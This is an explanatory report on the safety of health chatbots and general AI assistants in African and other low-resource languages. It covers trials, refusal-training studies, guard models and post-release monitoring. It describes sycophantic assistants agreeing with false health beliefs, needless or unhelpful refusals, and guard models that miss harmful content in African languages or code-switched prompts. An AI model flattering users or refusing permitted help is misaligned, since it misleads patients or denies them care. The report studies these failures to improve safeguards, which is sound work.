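English dominates this research in Africa. *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*, a review of 54 studies published up to October 2024, found that 40 involved English and seven involved Swahili. Amharic and Hausa appeared in three studies each, and Yoruba and Tigrinya in one each. The review team wrote for allAfrica that only two of the 54 studies measured an improvement in public health, such as better mood or stronger intentions to get vaccinated. The only system already in operation with a measured effect was the English vaccine chatbot. The review is now somewhat dated, and its coverage ended before the PROMPTS trial was published.

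Other studies mostly measure whether people like a service. *Designing conversational intelligence*, a review of chatbots for pregnant women and their partners, covers 15 studies in 12 countries with more than 12,000 participants. Average acceptability scores were 85–94%. These scores don't show whether the chatbots were accurate, because users might rate a sycophantic chatbot higher than one that corrected them.

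A few projects cover smaller languages. Digital Medic (2025), a Stanford initiative, described a randomized trial with 781 community health workers in western Kenya. The trial gave workers videos, reference materials and a WhatsApp chatbot that provides information on routine immunization in English and Dholuo, which has far fewer speakers than Swahili. A good result would be encouraging for other small languages, but if the trial compares the whole package with ordinary training, it won't show how much the chatbot contributed.

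In Assam, the Indian state with the highest maternal death rate, researchers have planned a two-year study of a chatbot for pregnant women. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* describes how they will measure its effect on visits before and after birth. In Malawi, health workers at a workshop wanted to keep a WhatsApp chatbot built for COVID-19 and extend it to other diseases. It worked only in Chichewa and English, which limited access for speakers of Malawi's other languages, according to *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*.

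### How many people use general assistants

Far more people ask general assistants about their health than use any of these services. According to OpenAI figures cited by the Center for Global Development, over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. PROMPTS has an estimated 700,000 users a year, who would each send about eight questions on average at the current rate.

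The ChatGPT figure covers the whole world and does not show how many people write in Hausa or Amharic. Even a count of conversations by language would be hard to interpret, because many people know more than one. A Hausa speaker who has had poor answers in Hausa might switch to English, so a low count for Hausa could mean that Hausa speakers don't use the assistant, or that they use it in English. National adoption figures have the same problem in countries such as Nigeria, where people speak hundreds of languages.

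The field studies offer some hints that people settle for a more widely spoken language when a service requires it. Mewari speakers used ASHABot in Hindi, and thousands of Kenyans and Nigerians used the vaccine chatbot in English. Because these people chose to take part, the studies can't show how many others gave up or never tried. Researchers could use a household survey to ask people, including those who have never used an assistant, which language they use for health questions and why.

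Switching to English probably improves the answers for people who read it well, since models tend to have more medical knowledge in English, but it may cause new mistakes for those who read it poorly, such as confusing "twice a day" with "every two days". People who can't switch at all depend most on the quality of answers in their own language, and they may have the fewest other sources of health information.

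### Why these results don't transfer to ChatGPT

PROMPTS and ASHABot are good evidence that local-language services can be useful, but not that a general assistant is safe in the same languages, even if both use the same model. ASHABot runs on GPT-4, which many people were also using through ChatGPT. ASHABot's low error rate depended on approved documents and on a design that let it decline questions, as it did with one in five during the pilot. Without those documents, GPT-4 would probably have answered many of the 75 questions that ASHABot left unanswered, and some of the answers would have been wrong.

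GPT-4 did far worse on medical questions in Amharic than in English, so a team that copied ASHABot into Amharic could not assume a 3% error rate, even with a carefully translated manual.

Suppose a pregnant woman writes that her legs are swollen and her head hurts, and that her aunt says this is normal. PROMPTS should recognize these as possible danger signs and alert a nurse, who can call her. A general assistant might also recognize them, or it might accept the aunt's explanation. Even if it told her to see a doctor, it normally couldn't contact a nurse at her clinic.

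One large advantage of general assistants is that people can ask them about almost anything. The same woman might want to know about her father's diabetes or her son's cough, and a pregnancy service would not be much help. General assistants could fill far more of the information gap than PROMPTS, but they can also go wrong in more ways. A direct test would be to give some Hausa speakers access to an ordinary assistant for several months and compare their health knowledge and decisions with those of people who kept using their usual sources.

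### Reports of harm

The ASHABot study describes a worker who mistakenly gave two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, each other's vaccines during a crowded vaccination session. She asked the chatbot, which said the babies could get the missed vaccines the following month. She told the researchers that this had relaxed her, and that otherwise she would have gone back to the families' homes repeatedly to check on the babies.

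The advice may have been correct, since the right response depends on which vaccines the babies received. The worker mentioned no injury. But the answer led her to make fewer checks, and she had asked the chatbot because she disliked asking her supervisors such questions. If the advice had been wrong, they might never have found out. The researchers learned of the exchange by interviewing her.

Few reported injuries would not show that these services are safe, partly because the studies are small. If each answer has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3 ÷ n. ASHABot gave 1,348 automatic answers to medical questions. Even if careful follow-up had found no serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as one in 450. At that rate, a service giving 15,000 answers a day would seriously harm about 33 people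 daily.

Trials can also miss outcomes among the people who fare worst. In the PROMPTS trial, women who had lost a pregnancy or a baby could decline the follow-up interview or answer a shorter survey, which was considerate but left less information about them. About 10% of eligible women did not complete the survey after birth. The share was similar in both groups, which makes a large undetected difference in outcomes less likely but does not rule out a few serious cases among the women who did not complete it.

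Outside a trial, people may not connect an injury with a chatbot's answer. About 22% of the women in the PROMPTS trial already had a high-risk condition, so complications would have occurred without any bad advice. If a baby dies after a chatbot wrongly calls a symptom normal, the family may never suspect the message, and the clinic may not know the message exists. Often only the user and the company have a record of a conversation with a general assistant, and someone has to look for such cases to find them.

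The same limits make it hard to show that a service saves lives. Kenya's maternal death rate is more than five times the United Nations target of 70 per 100,000 births. At five times the target, or 350 per 100,000, a trial the size of the PROMPTS one would have about 11 deaths in each group on average. A difference of five deaths between the groups, in either direction, could easily be due to chance.

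## Trials of safeguards

Field trials can miss rare harms, so developers also need to test safeguards directly before many people rely on an assistant. The table lists safeguards with the failures they could fix.

| Failure | Safeguards that could help |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not know the answer | Retrieval grounding, translation through English, admitting uncertainty |
| It agrees with a false premise | Instructions to reason first, documents that address the false claim |
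| It complies with a harmful request | Multilingual safety training, guard models |
| It cannot help in an emergency | Escalation |

Instructions to reason before answering reduced sycophancy in six well-resourced languages. Most of the newer trials concern harmful requests instead.

### Refusal training in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to refuse in one language also refuses in others. The experiments started with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These models complied with most harmful requests, so any later refusals came largely from the new training.

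The researchers built a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer without a separate reward model. They trained on 2,889 examples in each of 12 languages. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests in the six languages with less data: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

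| Languages used in training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

For the large model, training in all 12 languages worked best. After English-only training, it still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12. But the full set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of training. Training a model on an equally large English set would separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more training.

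English-only training seemed to work well for the small model, but it reduced the share of answers in the user's own language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with no more than 2% of the harmful requests, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence, so someone who doesn't read English would learn nothing from the refusal. In the governments' joint exercise, by contrast, Vij and colleagues found that refusals in most languages came with reasons or an ethical alternative.

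The training had little effect on general knowledge. After training in all 12 languages, average scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell by about 0.3 points in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. The small model also wrote less fluent and less correct text, especially in the languages with less data.

The model may have learned to refuse harmless requests too, because every training example showed it refusing a harmful request and none showed it answering a harmless one. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not include a rate of needless refusals in their main results. A health service would need that number before using such a model.

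### How LASA works

Collecting safety examples in hundreds of languages would be expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, tried to make training in a few languages carry over to the rest. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, uses a model's middle layers, where the same question produces similar internal states in different languages. It has three stages:

1. Run the same questions through the model in several languages. At each layer, measure how strongly the internal states cluster by meaning and by language.
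2. Choose the layer where meaning most outweighs language. Train a small classifier on that layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, without changing the model itself.
3. Train the model to use the classifier's score when it answers, so that it refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones.

In symbols, the chosen layer is the one with the largest value of:

S(meaning) − S(language)

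Here S is the silhouette score, which is high when items in a group are close to one another and far from other groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was the 14th of 32 layers.

The training used only English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows how often two models then complied with harmful requests in Swahili, on two sets of test prompts. The third column gives the best result from six other training methods that used the same three languages.

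| Model and test | Before training | Best other method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% |

LASA was clearly better in Swahili, although Qwen still complied with a quarter of the HarmBench requests. In Bengali, one or two of the older methods did slightly better than LASA on HarmBench. Neither model's scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell.

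The training data included ordinary helpful conversations, which should discourage needless refusals, but the main results do not measure such refusals. Yang and colleagues also left out questions that are harmful or harmless depending on how the model answers. Such questions are common in health. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets and a person considering suicide might both ask how many tablets are dangerous, and a flat refusal could be the wrong response to either.

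### Languages left out of training

Safety training can carry over to languages it didn't include, though unevenly. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the small Llama in one language at a time. After training in English, it complied with 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it complied with slightly more in Latvian (8.1%) and with 35.0% in English. Training also carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

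LASA's gains depend on how well the model already understands a language. In Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on Swahili knowledge questions, then leveled off. This fits the finding by Aziz and colleagues that models often recognize a harmful request but fail to act on that recognition. LASA makes better use of what a model recognizes, but it can't do much when the model barely understands the request. Neither study tested Amharic, Hausa or Tigrinya, and Swahili has more text available than most African languages.

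Garbled answers can also make a model look safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages. It found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were incoherent or incomplete. On a 100-point scale for language quality, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 in the African languages and 74.1 in English, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 and 99.0, respectively. If a developer improved Llama's Hausa without improving its safety, the model might give harmful answers that people could use.

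### Guard models in African languages

A guard model can miss harmful content or flag harmless content. Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used F1 scores to test eight guard models on conversations about health, politics, religion and other subjects. They started with questions written by 155 experts in African countries. They used language models to turn each question into a set of rules for an assistant and two conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. They then translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages with Google Translate.

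The table shows the scores of six guard models. In the African column, both the rules and the conversations were translated. The last column comes mostly from a separate test by Azime and colleagues, which used a smaller version of DynaGuard. NeMoGuard's entry is inferred from its score, which would be impossible if the model had caught more than a few violations.

| Guard model | English | African languages | More common error in African languages |
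|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.4 | Missed harm |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 37.6 | Missed harm |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.9 | False alarms |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 67.0 | Not tested |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 75.4 | False alarms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 78.3 | Not tested |

If half the conversations broke the rules, as the design implies, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. In the African languages, CultureGuard did no better than that, and PolyGuard did worse.

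Across the models, the error rate also varied by language, from 24% in Swahili to 32% in Zulu and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Some guards did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B rose from 78.3 to 84.9 this way, with no extra work. DynaGuard did worse with English rules, so developers should test the rules in both languages.

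Many guards also have no category for health misinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests for articles based on false claims, such as the claim that an HPV vaccine causes infertility. The newest version flagged 42.6% of the English requests, 50.3% of the Urdu requests and 9.1% of the Igbo requests. The higher Urdu rate may not mean better detection, because the test included no harmless requests and so could not measure false alarms.

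False alarms matter a lot in a health service because harmful requests are rare. If ten of every 10,000 messages were harmful requests, a guard with a 5% false alarm rate would block about 500 harmless messages and catch at most ten harmful ones.

Training a guard on local examples appears to help. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with 270 million parameters on prompts in English and the ten African languages, and it performed about as well as guards up to 30 times larger. The test scenarios were new but came from the same process as the training prompts, so messages from real users could be harder. The small guard could run on cheap hardware, which would suit a health ministry with little money.

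The leading commercial models made few errors of either kind, so a developer could use one of them as the guard. However, their own safeguards can stop them from returning a verdict. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a grader, it returned no verdict on 36% of unsafe prompts in African languages, compared with 5% in English. It returned a verdict on all the safe prompts. A service could treat a missing verdict as a warning rather than approval.

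### Code-switched messages and short answers

*Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, on image-generator prompts that mixed English with other languages and on versions of the same prompts entirely in English. For 2.13% of the prompts, the guard flagged the English version but not the mixed one. It flagged fewer than 10% of prompts in either form, so it did not flag the mixed versions of more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English. Some of the English versions came from Google Translate, so a few of these differences may be due to translation errors.

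Guards that check an assistant's answers have similar gaps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that monitors an answer as the assistant writes it. No training example mixes languages, so the guard only partly covers code-switching. The English version misses harm more often than it raises false alarms, and the multilingual version does the opposite, so each needs its own threshold. The multilingual version can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens. If someone asks whether to stop taking insulin, a one-word "yes" might be too short for it to catch.

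### Translating through English

A service can translate a question into English, let the model answer, and translate the answer back. The model can then use its stronger English knowledge and safety training. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this using EuroLLM, a model that can translate and covers all 12 of their languages. Translation made the small Llama's answers more fluent and correct in the languages with less data, but it did not improve the large Llama's answers.

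A simple calculation suggests why. Let E be the model's accuracy in English, L its accuracy in the user's language, and t the chance that one translation preserves the meaning. If any translation error spoils the answer, translating helps only when:

E × t² > L

Suppose t, the chance that a single translation succeeds, is 97%, so both translations succeed about 94% of the time. A small model with 80% accuracy in English and 50% in Hausa would reach about 75% in Hausa through translation. A large model with 82% accuracy in English and 79% in Hausa would fall to about 77%.

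Translation quality also varies between languages, and translation may fail for the languages that most need help from English. A Stanford paper from February 2026, reported in Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, found that models such as GPT-4o translate medical text very well into Spanish but have trouble with Haitian Creole. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbors, after their translated conversations scored an average of 0.4 out of 100 in an automatic quality check.

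The same check suggests that instructions are harder to translate than conversation. The Igbo conversations scored 92, while the Igbo rules scored 43. Many of the rules began with "if", "when", "always" or "never". Medical advice often has the same form, and losing one of these words in translation can reverse its meaning. For example, "never stop insulin without asking a doctor" could become "stop insulin without asking a doctor".

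Translation errors can also change the timing of doses. Swahili speakers count the hours from dawn, so "saa mbili", literally "hour two", means eight o'clock. A patient who followed a literal translation would take a morning pill six hours late. Lopez Vera notes that medical translation systems also have trouble with regional varieties and figurative language. A system could easily mistranslate the Amharic term for anemia, "blood decline", as low blood pressure.

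Software can catch some of these errors by checking that the numbers, units and negative words in the translation match those in the English answer, and holding back any message where they don't. It would miss the error in the Swahili example, because "two" is a correct translation of the word. A service that translates advice about doses should therefore have bilingual clinicians test the common instructions first.

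### Approved documents, and what to do without them

Retrieval grounding works best when a service covers a limited set of subjects. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* describes an assistant that uses medically verified content to help patients recovering from surgery. Its developers tested it with 250 questions on 20 common recovery subjects, and physicians assessed 750 simulated conversations. A hospital can write approved answers on 20 subjects, but people ask general assistants about any subject.

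Khan and colleagues tested a broader use, in which a model looks up a claim before agreeing to write an article about it. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but results varied widely between languages and regions, which they attribute to unequal access to good sources. Retrieval is therefore likely to help least where information gaps are largest.

Even a good document may not address the question. A health ministry's leaflet on diabetes will probably recommend medicines and diet without mentioning ginger. If someone asks how much ginger cures diabetes, nothing in the leaflet contradicts the claim, and an assistant using it might add ginger to the advice on diet. Approved collections should include short corrections of common false beliefs as well as standard advice.

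When no approved document exists in the user's language, the service could look for one in English, since English pages greatly improved medical answers in Basque and Kazakh. It would have to translate the relevant passage and check that the advice applies in the user's country. An open web search in the user's language is riskier because it could lead into a data void. If the English collection also has nothing, as is likely for many local remedies, the assistant should say that it has no reliable source.

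### Admitting uncertainty

The chatbot for Indian health workers declined to answer 75 questions in its pilot, or one in five. The answers it withheld were not graded in the pilot, so it is unclear whether withholding them did more good than harm. If 60 of them would have been correct, the chatbot withheld 60 useful answers to avoid giving 15 wrong ones. Testers could find out by having the model answer every question, hiding the answers it would normally withhold from health workers, and asking clinicians to grade them.

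A service also needs a way to tell when an assistant is uncertain. It could ask the model each question several times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. This would catch guesses, but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from Hausa web pages.

The wording of warnings also matters. People soon skip a warning that appears at the end of every answer. An assistant is more useful if it says that it doesn't know whether a particular herb is safe with metformin, a common diabetes drug, and that the patient should keep taking the metformin and ask a pharmacist about the herb.

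### Escalation with few staff

PROMPTS can pass urgent messages to its nurses, but many services have no nurses, or only one who speaks the language. In that case, a more cautious system can reach fewer people in danger. Suppose a service gets 2,000 messages a day, 20 of them about emergencies, and its only nurse can handle 60. The table compares two settings for the software that flags urgent messages, assuming the nurse takes flagged messages in random order.

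| Setting (invented figures) | Emergencies flagged | Other messages flagged | Emergencies the nurse reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19 | 198 | About 5 |
| Strict | 15 | 40 | 15 |

The cautious setting flags more emergencies, but they get lost among 217 messages. Sorting the queue by urgency would help. So would an immediate automatic message that lists danger signs and tells people to go to a clinic without waiting for a reply, because it takes none of the nurse's time.

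People also have to be able to follow such advice. Telling a woman with heavy bleeding to go to a hospital is of limited use if the nearest one is four hours away and she has no transport. The service needs someone to keep its list of clinics, opening hours and ambulance numbers up to date. Testers should call the numbers at night and on weekends. If nobody answers, the service has no escalation in that area, even if its software flags every emergency correctly.

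### A pass mark for each language

Since these safeguards vary so much by language, a developer could decide language by language what an assistant may do. It would set pass marks before testing and restrict the riskier uses wherever the assistant missed one. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Language | Danger signs recognized (pass mark 98%) | False claims corrected (pass mark 90%) | Permitted uses |
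|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 95% | General information and advice on symptoms |
| Hausa | 91% | 93% | General information; people with symptoms get clinic details |
| Tigrinya | 84% | 70% | Approved leaflets and clinic details |

A high score in one column does not make up for a low score in the other. The assistant corrects false claims well in Hausa, but it would still miss 9% of danger signs. The developer should also set a pass mark for answering harmless questions.

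Testing an assistant properly in one language takes a fair but manageable amount of work. If the assistant recognizes the danger signs in all 150 test cases, the developer can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 2%. At ten minutes per case, a bilingual clinician could grade them in 25 hours. The cases should include misspellings, code-switching and everyday names for symptoms, since an assistant might pass a test in textbook Hausa and fail with real users.

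Some health services have begun to control releases in a similar way. *A Deployed Framework for Structured Clinical Extraction from Multi-Turn Health Conversations* (Gupta, Mbatuegwu and colleagues, 2027) describes a system already in use that must pass scenario-based tests before release.

### Voice assistants and the Somali case

Voice assistants can reach people who don't read, but they add more steps at which something can go wrong. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes checking the whole path from what a patient says to what the patient does next. The framework has six areas:

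- recognizing speech that matters clinically
- preserving the patient's meaning
- basing answers on local clinical practice
- recognizing risk and passing the patient to a person who can realistically help
- making sure the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
- governance of the whole system

Errors in these steps add up. If five steps each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, all five would work only 77% of the time. Testing only the language model would miss most of these failures.

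Before testing, the developer defines the assistant's intended use, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. Each area then needs its own evidence. Hussein sets no universal pass marks, but makes the safety conditions "non-compensatory", so good results elsewhere can't offset a critical failure.

The framework's example is a hypothetical Somali-language assistant that follows up with patients after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a red flag, a symptom that needs urgent attention, and that failure alone could prevent its release. If the assistant handled 990 of 1,000 calls well but failed on ten that all involved infected wounds, it would have a 99% success rate and might still be useless for the patients who most needed the call.

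Nobody has tested the framework. Hussein describes it as a conceptual proposal and calls for studies of its structure, its thresholds and its effect on patients. It might be too slow or expensive for a small health service, or clinicians might disagree about which failures are critical.

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes an early-stage project in London to adapt Dora, an assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery. Seven Turkish speakers discussed their experience of eye care and listened to a recorded call from Dora. Their comments will shape the Turkish version before a clinical trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital. A group this small can point out confusing questions, but measuring how often the assistant misses a complication would require a larger trial.

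### Limits on tasks instead of languages

The main objection to release conditions is that they could take help away from people who have no alternative. A Tigrinya speaker who loses access to an assistant may go back to misleading videos and end up worse informed, even though the developer's safety record would improve. Ahmed and Othman warn in *The AI Health Arms Race* of a widening global gap as large technology companies launch health platforms. Strict conditions could widen that gap further if companies decided that testing small languages was not worth the money.

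Speaking to people in their own language can also increase their use of health services. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* cites a study in which a multilingual voice agent called patients about bowel cancer screening. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% agreed to take a stool test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and Spanish is a well-resourced language, but the result suggests that an English-only service could miss people who would agree to be tested.

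Developers can avoid much of this loss by restricting tasks instead of whole languages. An assistant that is poor at judging symptoms in Tigrinya could still read out an approved leaflet on diabetes, explain how vaccines work or give a clinic's opening hours. It would decline to choose a dose or tell someone that chest pain is harmless, and would give the nearest clinic's details instead.

Such limits are harder to apply in a conversation than in a table. A woman might ask which foods are good in pregnancy and mention two messages later that she is bleeding. The assistant then has to detect that the task has changed, in a language in which it is bad at recognizing danger signs. A partial remedy is to start by giving everyone who asks about pregnancy a short list of danger signs, in wording that local clinicians have approved.

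People may also get around a restriction by asking in English or switching to an unrestricted assistant. Before restricting a task, a developer could ask a few hundred Tigrinya speakers where they would go instead, and test those alternatives with the same questions. If the alternatives were worse, the developer would do better to keep the task available with a clear warning and fix the problem quickly.

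## Ways to detect harm after release

Developers often rely on users' ratings, overall averages and automated detectors to notice problems after release. All three can miss an assistant that agrees with false health beliefs, especially in a language with few users.

### Why ratings and averages miss the harm

People rarely complain about an answer that agrees with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several versions of an assistant on everyday tasks. Users' average satisfaction rating was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the standard one.

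Ratings reveal some kinds of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations in which users seemed to adopt a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it got a much lower share. A patient who still believes in a ginger cure is more like the first group, so ratings may not reveal that harm.

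OpenAI's checks before release did not stop a flattering version of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users who tried the update early seemed to like it and that most other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It began a full withdrawal three days after the update had reached everyone. A similar fault that appeared only in Hausa could easily have lasted longer.

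Averages across all conversations can hide problems in small languages, which make up little of the data. In a sample of 600 conversations from a public collection, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% were in English and only one each was in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Another collection, *ShareChat* (2025), is 61.8% English and 18.0% Japanese, with every other language below 3%. English makes up a smaller share of actual use than of these collections. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

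Hausa is still a small part of any average. Suppose it accounts for 0.5% of conversations, and an update raises the rate of harmful answers in Hausa from 2% to 10%. The overall rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

### When equal flag rates hide unequal harm

Reporting each language separately prevents an average from hiding differences between languages, but the detector may also work less well in some languages. The invented figures below are for 10,000 answers each in English and another language.

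| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 (1%) | 225 (2.25%) |
| Share the detector catches | 90% | 40% |
| Answers flagged | 90 (0.9%) | 90 (0.9%) |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 135 |

The second language has more than twice as many harmful answers as the first, and the detector misses 13.5 times as many. But the company would see the same flag rate in both languages and might conclude that the assistant was equally safe in both.

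The table assumes that the detector never flags a harmless answer. More generally:

flag rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the true harm rate, c is the share of harmful answers the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. If f were 0.5% in the second language, a flag rate of 0.9% would mean a harm rate of only about 1%. A company therefore can't interpret a flag rate without knowing both c and f in that language.

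A real detector's performance can vary even more between languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that one guard model caught 70% of harmful prompts in English, 14% in Arabic and 13% in Hindi. If the model flagged no harmless prompts, equal flag rates would mean that harmful prompts were about five times as common in Arabic and Hindi as in English.

A better model may not close the gap between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The larger of two related guard models missed 8.6% of veiled hateful statements in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It missed fewer than the smaller model in nine languages but more in Arabic and Hindi. Its false alarm rate was lowest in Hindi, so a company that counted only false alarms would think the model worked best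 in that language. The tests did not cover health, and all three authors have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior.

To find what share of harmful answers a detector catches, native speakers have to read answers it did not flag. This takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 2.25%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 22 harmful ones. If the detector caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be from about 20% to 60%. A cheaper option is to test the detector on 200 harmful answers written in Hausa by clinicians. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points, although written examples may be easier to catch than real ones.

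### How many conversations to grade

A company can also compare languages without a detector by having native speakers grade random conversations. The number needed depends on the size of the difference it wants to find. For two harm rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for each language is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. To distinguish a harm rate of 2% from one of 4%:

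n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

A sample of 100 conversations per language would contain about two harmful ones in the first language and four in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Distinguishing the rates in the detector example, 1% and 2.25%, would require about 1,600 conversations per language.

When a company compares many languages, one will come last even if the assistant performs equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. With 400 cases, they still differed by 4.6 points. A company should compare the gap it observes with the gap it would expect by chance.

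An AI grader can reduce the number of answers people have to read. Khan and colleagues found that two automated graders agreed with native speakers about 90% of the time on whether a model had written a false article. Suppose a grader is right about 90% of both harmful and harmless answers, and 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful. It would flag 180 harmful answers and 980 harmless ones. People would have 1,160 answers to read instead of 10,000, but would miss 20 harmful ones. They should also read some unflagged answers, because the grader may do worse in Hausa. Vij and colleagues concluded from the governments' joint tests that automated graders still need human oversight.

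### Choosing a method

Grading conversations is only one of several ways to look for harm. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Method | Best at detecting | Likely delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed health questions | Wrong answers after an update | Days | Native-speaking graders |
| Paired questions | Agreement with false claims | Days | Twice as much grading |
| Samples of company logs | Problems in real conversations | Weeks | Graders and privacy controls |
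| Tiplines | Claims that people doubt | Hours to days | Fact-checkers |
| Health workers' reports | Injuries and abandoned treatment | Days to months | Staff time |
| Incident databases | Rare, serious cases | Months | Investigators and editors |
| Surveys | Changes in belief and behavior | Months | Interviewers |

### Repeated audits with fixed and paired questions

Outside researchers can run audits without a company's permission. They could ask an assistant the same 200 health questions every month, three times each, and have native speakers with medical training grade the answers. At two minutes per answer, grading would take 20 hours a month for each language.

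They should also repeat the questions after every major update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Using the same questions each time makes small changes easier to detect. If six answers changed from right to wrong after an update and none changed the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be about 3%.

Fixed questions can become outdated or end up in a model's training data. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check the test cases, and that researchers keep them out of training data and refresh them regularly. Replacing every question would make it impossible to compare results from month to month, so a monthly audit could keep 150 questions and replace 50.

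Each question should also have a version with a false premise. Suppose an assistant answers 170 of the 200 neutral questions correctly, but agrees with the false premise in 34 of those 170 cases. If it agrees in 60 cases after an update and its neutral score is still 170, it has become more sycophantic without losing knowledge.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a new model continues real conversations where earlier models were sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations as feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. A company could run the same test on health conversations in Hausa if enough Hausa speakers shared theirs.

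Audits miss anything the testers did not think to ask about, such as a new rumor that no one has yet added to the list of test questions. They also may not match how people use an assistant, for example by voice or over many conversations.

### Sampling a company's logs by language

Logs show what people really ask, but they contain very private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets Anthropic study conversations without staff reading them:

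1. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system records features such as its language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any that still reveal private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in several languages, Clio matched the correct categories 94% of the time. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single very dangerous answer, and it can't show what people did afterwards.

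Anthropic used this approach to measure sycophancy in a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. After keeping only unique users, it found about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. An automated grader judged 9% of them sycophantic. When users pushed back against Claude, the rate was 18%. About 27% of the guidance conversations, or roughly 10,000, were about health and wellness.

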